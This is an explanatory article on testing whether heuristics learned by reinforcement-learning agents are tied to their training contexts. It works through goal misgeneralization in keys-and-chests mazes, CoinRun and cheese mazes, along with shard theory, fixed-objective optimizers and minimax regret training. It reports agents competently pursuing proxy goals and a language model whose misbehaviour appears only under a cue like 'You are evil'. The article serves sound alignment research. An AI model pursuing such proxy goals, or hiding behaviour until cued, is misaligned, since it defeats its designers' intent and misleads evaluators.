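# How to test whether a learned heuristic is tied to its training contexts or general

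## The question and the terms it needs

A system that learns from reward picks up some habits involving things that never earned it reward. For example, an agent (a program that acts) might play a computer game made up of mazes containing keys and chests. The agent collects a key by walking onto it. Walking onto a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. After practice in many thousands of mazes, the agent goes for keys as well, because every chest it opened took a key.

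An agent trained in mazes with keys and chests may pick up keys wherever it sees them, or only where some feature of the training mazes is present, such as many chests. We can't tell which habit it has by watching it in those mazes, because both habits produce the same actions there.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues built this game for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Suppose an observer has to predict what such an agent will do in a maze with few chests and many keys. If the agent picks up every key it sees, it will waste much of its time on keys that open nothing. If it picks up keys only where chests outnumber them, it may walk past the one key it needs and earn no reward. An observer who knows only that the agent "has learned to open chests" will underestimate how many keys it collects in the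 first case and overestimate it in the second.

### Vocabulary

Such an agent is trained with reinforcement learning. A training algorithm lets the agent act, adds up a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The policy is the rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. In the maze game, it is a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and outputs a move.

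A heuristic here is a learned tendency to act in a certain way towards a certain kind of object, such as "pick up keys" or "head for cheese". Its context is every feature of the situation other than that object. These features are too many to list, so a claim about context has to be about a particular one, such as the layout of the walls or the ratio of chests to keys. A heuristic is broadly reinforced if training rewarded it, directly or through its results, in many different contexts.

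A context-bound heuristic operates only where certain features of the training contexts are present. A context-general one operates across a stated range of contexts, including some that lack features shared by all the training contexts. A key-collecting heuristic could easily be general with respect to wall layout but bound with respect to the ratio of chests to keys, so either label means little unless the dimension is named. Experimenters test whether a heuristic is bound or general by using held-out contexts, which are kinds of situations they exclude from training and use only for testing.

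Some of the evidence comes from inside the network, so describing it requires the terms layer, activation and channel. A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes numbers from earlier layers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes the results on. An activation is any number the network computes this way while processing an input. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In networks that process images, many layers arrange their activations in grids called channels, and each channel responds to one learned pattern at each place in the image. The pattern may be something a person can recognise, such as a piece of cheese.

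### Why training reward cannot settle the matter

The difficulty is one of logic, and a few symbols make it plain. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns over the training mazes. This number depends only on what $\pi$ does in situations that come up in those mazes. If two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ act alike in all such situations, then

$$J(\pi_1) = J(\pi_2),$$

whatever the two would do anywhere else.

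Let $\pi_1$ collect every key it can reach, and let $\pi_2$ collect keys only while the remaining chests outnumber the remaining keys. Every training maze starts with twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest removes one of each, so chests outnumber keys until the end of the maze, and the two policies take identical steps. A perfect score would rule out policies that perform worse, but it would not distinguish these two. The training algorithm uses only reward, so it has no basis for preferring either one.

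Adding more mazes of the same sort does not help. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 procedurally generated levels, in which the layout varied but the same one of the two objects was always scarcer. They point out that this kind of variety does not prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal, and that training has to vary the feature that distinguishes the rival goals.

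*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler imaginary case. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. The two would lead to different behavior in mazes with blue doors or red objects that are not doors, but the agent encounters these only after training.

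Training can fail to separate two heuristics even when they are not exactly equivalent on the training data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a game in which an agent gains reward for gathering apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. In short training episodes of 25 steps, monsters are nearly always present. An agent that always prefers shields to apples does well in these episodes, as does one that prefers shields only when monsters are present. The training data did distinguish the two preferences, since the agent sometimes got reward for eating an apple but never for picking up a shield. Shah and colleagues argue that this was not enough to rule out always preferring shields, because an agent that did so would still perform well in training.

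When reward does not decide the outcome, Shah and colleagues point to the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, and to chance, such as the random weights it starts from. Langosco and colleagues add two guesses about which stand-ins for the intended goal a network will favour. It may favour features that are simpler for it to use, and events that happen more often than the rewarded one. Keys fit the second description fairly well, since the agent meets a key before every chest it opens. These are reasons to expect one result over another in a given case, but finding out which one occurred still requires a test.

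### Goal misgeneralization

This ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered around obstacles, but it accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward.

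When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one spot and did nothing coherent. This second failure is a capability failure, not goal misgeneralization. The reward was not at fault in either case, because the agent earned it only for visiting the spheres in the right order. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from reward misspecification, in which designers specify a reward that does not capture what they want.

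"Competent pursuit" needs a definition, and Langosco and colleagues offer a formal one. Take a trajectory $\tau$, a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. One hypothesis is that something pursuing a reward function $R$ produced it. The other is that a "device" $d$ produced it, a policy with no goal that merely maps observations to actions. Averaging over all the candidates of each type gives two probabilities:

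$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each candidate was beforehand. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

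Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's former location and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in anything larger. For their games, they propose a goal that fits what the agent does and allow that another goal might fit as well.

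Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that applies outside reinforcement learning. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model could carry out the intended task in the new setting, but behaves in a way that is consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one. They say the model need not represent a goal internally.

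That last clause lets the definition cover heuristics. An agent that gathers useless keys and leaves chests unopened would satisfy it even if the agent had no internal plan to own keys. Whether a heuristic is general and whether a goal has misgeneralized are separate questions. For example, a habit of collecting keys everywhere does no harm in places where keys are always useful. If the habit is tied to certain contexts, it can instead fail by switching off where the agent needs it, which may look more like incompetence than a wrong goal.

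### Two views of what training produces

In September 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published an essay, "The shard theory of human values", whose terms many people in AI alignment now use to discuss this question. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as influences on decision-making, formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit the friend, for similar situations.

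Shard theory began with people, but its proponents also apply it to machines. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes it as a research programme on how the schedule of reinforcement shapes what a learner comes to value. A reference entry by Udell and Noosphere89 describes a shard as a computation in a network that steers behaviour when the context activates it, and says that reinforcement makes it more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. For the key-collecting agent, the prediction depends on what counts as "similar". The theory suggests that the agent's triggers will reflect its history of reward, but it does not specify in advance how different a new maze can be from the training mazes before the habit stops.

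On the other view, a capable agent pursues one objective in every situation. Hubinger and colleagues describe how training could produce such an agent. A trained network may be an optimizer, which they define as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Because the network uses that objective to compute its behaviour, they expect the behaviour to keep serving the objective when circumstances change, even where this no longer achieves what the designers rewarded. They do not claim that every network works like this, and they leave open whether internal search is enough to give a system coherent objectives.

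The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticizes the strong form of the view in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), which lists what the view assumes about artificial general intelligence: the system has a single final goal, nothing inside the system can alter it, and an outermost loop aimed at that goal controls which abilities the system uses and when. Nostalgebraist calls this loop a wrapper and objects that people plan and reason well without one, while their goals shift over the years. A reply posted under the essay is closer to Pope and Turner's view. Its writer thinks that real learning systems have something more like a spread of possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as new situations arise.

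The essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* defends the fixed objective. It grants that shard theory seems to describe a real stage in the formation of an agent's values, but argues that training across sufficiently diverse environments must eventually produce an agent that pursues the rewarded quantity itself, because any other goal would sooner or later distract it. A comment on the essay points out that a clever agent that cares about something merely correlated with reward can get through training just as well. As in the red-door problem, the training algorithm cannot distinguish this agent from one that cares about reward.

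A context-bound habit is not proof of shard theory, nor is a context-general one proof of a fixed objective. An agent whose single objective was to open chests would treat keys as a means and could well leave surplus keys alone, so its key-collecting would depend on context. A shard might have triggers so broad that it operated in every maze tested. The two views differ over what produces the behaviour, and a test of the heuristic bears on them only if they predict different results.

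### Two families of test

Behavioural tests put the agent in a held-out context, one it did not encounter in training, and record what it does. A useful held-out context is also a distinguishing context, in which rival explanations of the behaviour predict different actions. In a no-use test, following the heuristic cannot bring any reward, as when a key-collecting agent already holds a key for every remaining chest.

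Internal tests examine the network's activations or change them. An experimenter can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations to test whether the network represents a key or a piece of cheese. Activation patching replaces some activations with those the network computed on another input, to find out what the replaced activations control. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the experimenter adds to or subtracts from the activations to change behaviour without retraining. Much of the work on heuristics of this kind concerns a single network, studied by Turner and others, that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese.

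Hubinger and colleagues give a reason for wanting both families. They define an optimizer by the algorithm inside it, not by its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

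## Four explanations that fit the same training record

An agent that picked up every key in training may have done so for at least four different reasons. It may have a general heuristic, active wherever it sees a key, or a cue-gated one, active only alongside a cue that all the training mazes shared, such as chests that outnumber keys. It may instead have many separate habits, such as one for keys at the end of a corridor and another for keys beside a chest, which together happen to cover the training mazes. Or it may have no standing tendency towards keys, and work out each time whether a key would help it open a chest. In the training mazes the answer was always yes, so this calculation leaves the same record as a habit would.

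*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) contains a clear example of cue-gating in a language model. The experimenters trained the model on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways, and placed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. Without such an instruction, the trained model very rarely misbehaved. The instruction "You are evil" readily brought the bad behaviour back, and instructions that only mentioned writing code brought back some of it. A tester who used only the default settings would have thought the model had not learned the behaviour.

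The four explanations make different predictions once the agent leaves its training mazes.

| Explanation | A useful key in a new context | A key that cannot help (no-use test) | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| General heuristic | Picks it up | Picks it up | The same key-related activations drive movement in every context |
| Cue-gated heuristic | Picks it up only if the cue is present | Picks it up only if the cue is present | Key-related activations affect movement only when the cue's activations are present too |
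| Many separate habits | Picks it up if the maze closely resembles some training mazes | Picks it up if the maze closely resembles some training mazes | Different activations matter in different contexts, and disabling one set leaves the other habits intact |
| Case-by-case calculation | Picks it up | Leaves it | Some activations track whether the agent needs a key, and changing them changes its behaviour |

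These are pure cases, and a real network may mix them. A single test can also fail to distinguish two of them. For example, in a maze with one chest and five keys on the floor, an agent that already holds a key has no use for more. The cue "chests outnumber keys" is also missing, so an agent that ignores the keys may be calculating whether they are useful or may lack its cue. If the experimenter takes away the key it holds, a calculating agent will pick up one key and open the chest, while a cue-gated agent will still ignore all five.

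### Strength, intrinsic value and competence

Generality is easy to confuse with strength, which is how much a heuristic can outweigh. Suppose an agent goes for whichever object has the greater pull. A key has a pull of 1.0 in training mazes and 0.5 in a new kind of maze, while a chest has a pull of 0.7 in both. The agent will choose the key in the training mazes and the chest in the new ones. An observer might conclude that the key heuristic had switched off, but it still has half its original pull, which would be enough to move the agent if no chest were in view. A test of generality therefore has to keep the rival attractions constant or remove them.

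Strength can be measured separately. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, ran 100 episodes for every pair, and recorded which object it reached first. From these records they gave each object a score $s$ such that

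$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. These scores measure how strongly each object attracts the agent in one family of mazes. An experimenter would have to repeat the measurement in other families to learn whether the attraction is general.

A heuristic can also be general without the agent valuing its object for its own sake. An agent that calculates will collect keys in any kind of maze where they open chests, but only as a means. A cue-gated agent might gather dozens of useless keys in mazes full of chests and ignore keys everywhere else. No-use tests help show whether the agent treats keys as a means, while held-out contexts where keys are still useful help show how widely it collects them.

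Competence is how well the agent carries out whatever it is attempting. Langosco and colleagues include it in their definition of goal misgeneralization by comparing agents with devices. The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which applies it to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device model predicts each move from the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. The agent model takes each balloon in turn as a possible goal and counts how many moves were among the best ones for reaching it. Each model allows for some mistakes and gives a probability for the whole path.

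Orseau and colleagues began by treating the two models as equally likely. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device model by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent model by more than 900 to one. A roundabout path still counted as goal-directed. The odds strongly favored the agent model even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

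This comparison scores a path through a particular environment, so a high score doesn't show how the agent would behave elsewhere. An agent with a context-bound key heuristic could score as highly goal-directed in the training mazes, and just as highly in a held-out maze where it ignored keys but went efficiently to something else. An agent with a general heuristic might turn towards every key it saw but keep getting stuck behind walls, which would lower its score and leave it with few keys. Recording the agent's first step at a junction, as well as whether it eventually gets the key, helps to distinguish an agent that doesn't head for keys from one that does but lacks the skill to reach them.

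Shah and colleagues suggest separating them another way, by provisionally counting a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do it well with much less tuning than a model starting from scratch. By that standard, an agent that ignores keys in a new maze but collects them expertly after a little extra training already had the skill. The agent-device definition is also incomplete. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but do not define how low the reward must be.

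### Why breadth might produce generality

There is a simple argument that rewarding a heuristic in many contexts makes it general. Suppose the agent's tendency to pick up a key in context $i$ is $w_0 + w_i$. The shared weight $w_0$ contributes whenever a key is visible, and $w_i$ contributes only in context $i$. Training pushes the tendency towards a target of 1 in each of $n$ equally frequent contexts, by reducing the average squared error

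$$L = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - w_0 - w_i)^2.$$

Gradient descent is the standard training method that repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If every weight starts at zero, the context weights all stay equal to one another. Call their common value $v$ and the remaining error $e = 1 - w_0 - v$. With step size $\eta$, each step changes the weights by

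$$\Delta w_0 = \eta e, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{\eta e}{n}.$$

The shared weight grows $n$ times as fast because it learns in every context, while each context weight learns in only one. So $w_0 = nv$ throughout. Training stops when $w_0 + v = 1$, which gives

$$w_0 = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Training has not changed the weight specific to a new context, so the agent's response there is just $w_0$. That is 0.50 after one training context, 0.91 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. In this model, a heuristic reinforced in many contexts is mostly general, with a small separate habit for each training context.

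More generally, gradient descent in linear models of this sort finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the training data (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024, *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*). Minimising $w_0^2 + n(1-w_0)^2$ again gives $w_0 = n/(n+1)$. The contexts therefore need not be equally frequent, as long as training continues until the error is gone. The model learns rare contexts more slowly, but they affect the final weights just as much.

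Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a similar effect in models trained to add the hidden values of two items. The models learned the training pairs perfectly, but their answers for new pairs were too small by a constant factor because part of each learned answer was specific to its training pair. The researchers call this a memorization leak. Their formula gives a factor of about 0.67 in one example where every training pair included the same item. With five such items instead of one, the factor would rise to 0.91. Image-processing networks trained on pairs of pictures showed the same shrinkage, which generally lessened as the training set grew. This supports the shape of the curve, although these networks learned from correct answers and a maze agent learns from reward.

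### When the contexts share more than the object

The derivation assumes that the training contexts have nothing in common except the key. Now suppose that they all share a cue as well, and give the cue its own weight $w_c$. The key and the cue are present on exactly the same occasions, so their weights grow together and end up equal:

$$w_0 = w_c = \frac{n}{2n+1}.$$

In a new maze that contains the cue, the response is close to 1 when $n$ is large. In a new maze without the cue, the response stays below 0.5 however many contexts the agent trained in. With a hundred training contexts that all contain the cue, it is 0.50 after rounding. It rises to 0.67 if one of the hundred lacks the cue, and to 0.92 if ten do. Training in a few contexts where the key appears without the cue therefore makes the heuristic far more general than training in thousands where the two appear together.

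The even split also depends on the key and the cue having equally strong signals. If the cue's signal is twice as large, its weight learns twice as fast and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so the cue ends up producing four-fifths of the response and the key one-fifth. Brown and Young found that such differences in salience matter in practice. In training, the colour and shape of the goal always occurred together. When Brown and Young separated them, shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross was the most influential shape, and black was the least influential feature.

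Brown and Young also fitted a linear model of how training changes the value an agent gives to each feature. In a simplified version where shape and colour count equally, an agent trained on a red cross would give a blue cross half the value of the red one, the same 0.50 as above. They found that agents trained on more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object, as the breadth argument predicts. But an agent that already valued one feature of its new goal learned less about the other. The linear model produces this effect too, because when a cue already accounts for most of the response, little error remains to change the key's weight. Breadth may therefore have less effect on an agent that already relies on a cue. These results come from one network design and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training sequence. The order of training accounted for only a small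 part of the differences in the agents' choices, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted them almost as well.

*Attacca* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that receive a picture of an object and have to find it in a simulated world. Earlier methods took the picture from the same world as the demonstration, so the agent could match the background and ignore the object, even when a mask marked the object. The researchers instead used pictures of the same kind of object from other worlds, and performance improved across a range of backgrounds.

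### When cues gate one another

The argument's other main assumption is that the contributions of different cues are added together. A network may instead multiply them, so that the key has an effect only when the cue is present. If the response is $w \times k \times c$, where $k$ and $c$ are 1 when the key and the cue are present and 0 otherwise, training will bring $w$ to 1. The response without the cue will then be zero for any number of training contexts, whereas the additive model would leave about half the response in place.

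Lippl and Stachenfeld tested networks on a task with this kind of gate, where a context signal determined which of two features gave the correct answer. They held some combinations of features out of training. When they held out the most, the context signal alone could predict the answer for two-thirds of the training examples. The networks learned to use it as a shortcut and did worse than chance on the combinations they had not seen. When the researchers held out fewer combinations, the shortcut worked less well in training and the networks did better than chance on the unseen ones.

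Training on a broad range of tasks can produce a general heuristic even in a network with gating. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analysed simplified networks in *The Neural Race Reduction*, where gates open different pathways for different tasks. Each task connected one kind of input to one kind of output. A network could learn a separate pathway for each task or send many tasks through a shared one. Shared pathways came to dominate because more tasks trained them, so they learned faster. This is similar to how $w_0$ grows faster than the context weights. In tests with images, the networks handled untrained combinations of input and output almost perfectly once training covered about 40% of the possible combinations.

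This happened only when the networks started with small weights. Networks that started with large weights learned the trained combinations just as well but failed on the untrained ones. The result is also limited as evidence about key-collecting, because every input and output in the tests was familiar from training and only the combinations were new. Saxe and colleagues therefore show how a network can recombine contexts it knows, but not whether it would carry a habit into a context with wholly unfamiliar features.

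### General along which dimension

Suppose an agent trains in 100,000 mazes with different walls, and the cheese is always in the top right corner. The training is very broad in wall layout but has only one context for cheese position. The corner is then a cue that every maze shares. If the network registers the corner and the cheese equally strongly, the additive model predicts a response of about 0.5 to cheese elsewhere.

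A context can be written as a list of characteristics, $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_k)$, where $c_1$ might be the wall layout, $c_2$ the position of the cheese and $c_3$ the size of the maze. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews contextual reinforcement learning, which makes such characteristics explicit in training. A heuristic is general along dimension $j$ over a stated range if the agent's tendency stays close to its training level when $c_j$ takes any value in that range and the other characteristics keep values familiar from training.

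A claim that a heuristic is general has to state the range, because the heuristic may fade gradually. Peli and Alex analysed the cheese-seeking network statistically and found that distance affected its behaviour fairly smoothly, with no sharp threshold. For a heuristic like that, the claim also has to state a minimum response, such as 80% of the training response.

A heuristic can generalize along each of two dimensions separately and still fail when both change at once. An agent might find the cheese in any maze of the usual size and in large mazes with familiar layouts, but fail in large mazes with unfamiliar layouts. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because five characteristics with ten values each give 100,000 kinds of maze.

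## Choosing held-out contexts that can separate the explanations

An experimenter who cannot test every combination has to choose a few kinds of held-out context, and most new situations won't separate the explanations. For example, an agent that learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top left corner may be heading for the cheese or for the corner. A thousand new mazes with cheese in that corner would show whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar walls, but both explanations predict the same path through every maze. Moving the cheese doesn't always help. If the cheese is in the only corridor leading to the corner, the agent will run into it whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. If walls cut the cheese off, the agent will miss it in both cases.

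Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define which situations can tell two goals apart. They call each situation, such as a particular maze, a level $\theta$. The true goal $R$ is the reward function the designers intend, and the proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ is a stand-in that mostly leads to the same behaviour in training. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under $R$, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

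$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than $C$:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi';\theta).$$

Because the definition says "at least one", a level can count as distinguishing even when both explanations predict the same behavior. In the corner mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, touching the cheese ends the level. If the only way to the corner leads through the cheese, no policy can reach the corner, so all policies tie for the proxy goal, including one that stands still. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a real agent heading for the corner would walk into the cheese. An experimenter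 has to check what the particular rival explanation predicts, as well as how the level is classified.

The definitions refer to lost reward because training acts on reward, but a test needs only a difference in actions. If a spare key lies on one of two equally short routes to a chest, an agent drawn to keys will favour that route without losing any reward. This maze could reveal the habit even though training on it could not remove it.

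### CoinRun

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2022 and uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still reached the right-hand end competently, but they generally ignored the coin.

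To find out how much the fixed position mattered, the researchers trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomising it in 2% of the levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin and ran to the end of the level, and randomising it in more levels reduced this further. They also recorded how often each agent died or got stuck in levels like its training levels, because otherwise an agent that had become worse at the game could be mistaken for one that ignored the coin.

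The agents might have learned to run right, or they might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been beside it. Langosco and colleagues separated these explanations by making the wall passable. An agent attracted to the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

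Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to correct the actor, the part that chooses moves. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the wall was passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, while the actor carried on through it. The two parts had learned different proxies, so an experimenter who looked only at the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall.

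The critic's estimates also help show whether the network responded to coins only in certain contexts or not at all. An agent that ignores coins in the middle of a level might still respond to them near the end wall, where they appeared in training. If the critic had assigned value to coins only in that context, its estimates there should have been higher with a coin in view. They weren't, which suggests that the critic assigned no extra value to coins even there. The actor might still have learned to favour coins in that context, but its behaviour in ordinary training levels can't show whether it did, because running right reaches the coin anyway.

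Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged their results over 10 training runs. Agents trained with the coin at the end again ran past coins in the middle. When the coin's position varied over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level was therefore enough to produce a heuristic that was general over the whole range of positions, even though training covered only part of that range. Langosco and colleagues had broken the link by scattering the coin widely in a few levels, while Shah and colleagues moved it a short way in most levels.

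### Chance, skill and attraction

An agent that only runs right will touch many coins by accident, so its score in held-out levels means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline agent that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's score alone therefore doesn't show that it usually seeks the coin.

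The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be luck, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.6 points if both agents played 50,000 levels. But it could still come from skill at surviving, because the baseline agent made no attempt to avoid obstacles. Suppose the coin lies in the path of a rightward runner in 70% of levels. A runner that ignores the coin will score 56% if it survives long enough to reach it in 80% of those levels, and 59.5% if it survives in 85%. Armstrong and colleagues consider this explanation plausible. When they looked at what their agent did, they saw that it kept moving right past the coin, and in one level it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

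A better baseline removes the coin and changes nothing else. The same trained agent plays the same levels, and the experimenter counts how often it passes through the place where the coin would have been. Its skill is equal in both conditions, so any difference in score must come from seeing the coin. Shah and colleagues ran this test, and their original agent scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often, even when the coin had always been at the end in training, which suggests that seeing the coin still influenced them somewhat. The two groups used different networks and training algorithms, so both findings may be right.

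Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. The raw percentages are therefore not comparable.

The 2023 study was designed to demonstrate a proprietary method from Aligned AI, where two of its authors worked. The method collected unrewarded images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins and proposed two reward functions that fitted the original training. A person could then choose between them by looking at one example of each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. By then it had practised in levels with random coins, so such levels were no longer held out. Its score is evidence of how well the method resolves an ambiguity, but cannot show that the original training produced a general coin-seeking heuristic.

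A test also needs an estimate of the highest achievable score, because some levels may be impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed walls and cheese at random, which sometimes left the cheese out of reach. They estimated the highest achievable score from agents trained entirely on the type of level used in the test. An agent that reaches the cheese in 80% of such levels may be doing almost as well as possible.

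### How rare the informative levels can be

The 2022 experiments left open how few distinguishing levels training can contain before the agent learns the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues approached this question with a theorem. In their setup, a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing and the rest are not. After training, the agent faces levels of which a larger share $\beta$ is $C$-distinguishing. Rewards are scaled so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1. Because real training does not find a perfect policy, the theorem allows training to produce any policy whose average reward is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

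Theorem 1 is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy $\pi$ is optimal for the proxy goal in the new mix and satisfies both

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C,$$

where $\Lambda$ stands for a mix of levels. In words, if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerance, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere still counts as approximately optimal in training.

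To prove this, let $\pi$ pursue the proxy goal in every level, and in distinguishing levels let it do so in a way that loses more than $C$. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In the new mix, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels. For example, if $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an agent that always runs to the corner passes as well trained. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, that agent will lose more than 0.45 on average.

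The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but it doesn't show that training will find one. To test this, the researchers built three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and in the third, the agent opened chests with keys. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents with 0% and 100%.

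Standard training draws levels at random from a fixed mix. In the corner game and the key game, agents trained this way pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this, even though the researchers had given the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's to make it more likely to follow the dish. These figures and the 2% in CoinRun suggest that no single threshold applies across games. Training that included a few levels that would have penalised the alternative is therefore not enough to show that a heuristic is general.

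The researchers checked competence in two ways. The agents generally scored well in non-distinguishing levels, so they could still navigate. In distinguishing levels, the agents with low true scores often reached the corner or the dish, which means they were going efficiently to the wrong place.

#### Minimax regret training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied a form of training that seeks out distinguishing levels. It uses regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn in the same level:

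$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

An automatic level-chooser, called the adversary, picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce it. The ideal result is a policy that minimises its worst-case average regret:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Mazes that expose the proxy then become common in training, even if they were rare at the start.

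Theorem 2 assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level. A single policy could then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible true reward in every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the one it meets later.

The designers do not need to know the proxy in advance, but the adversary must be able to produce the kinds of levels the agent will encounter, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The guarantee can weaken when the agent observes only part of its surroundings.

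The adversary has to choose mazes with high regret, not just low reward. An adversary that minimised reward would choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. Every policy scores zero there, so the agent has nothing to learn. When the researchers tried this, the agents failed to perform well in any levels.

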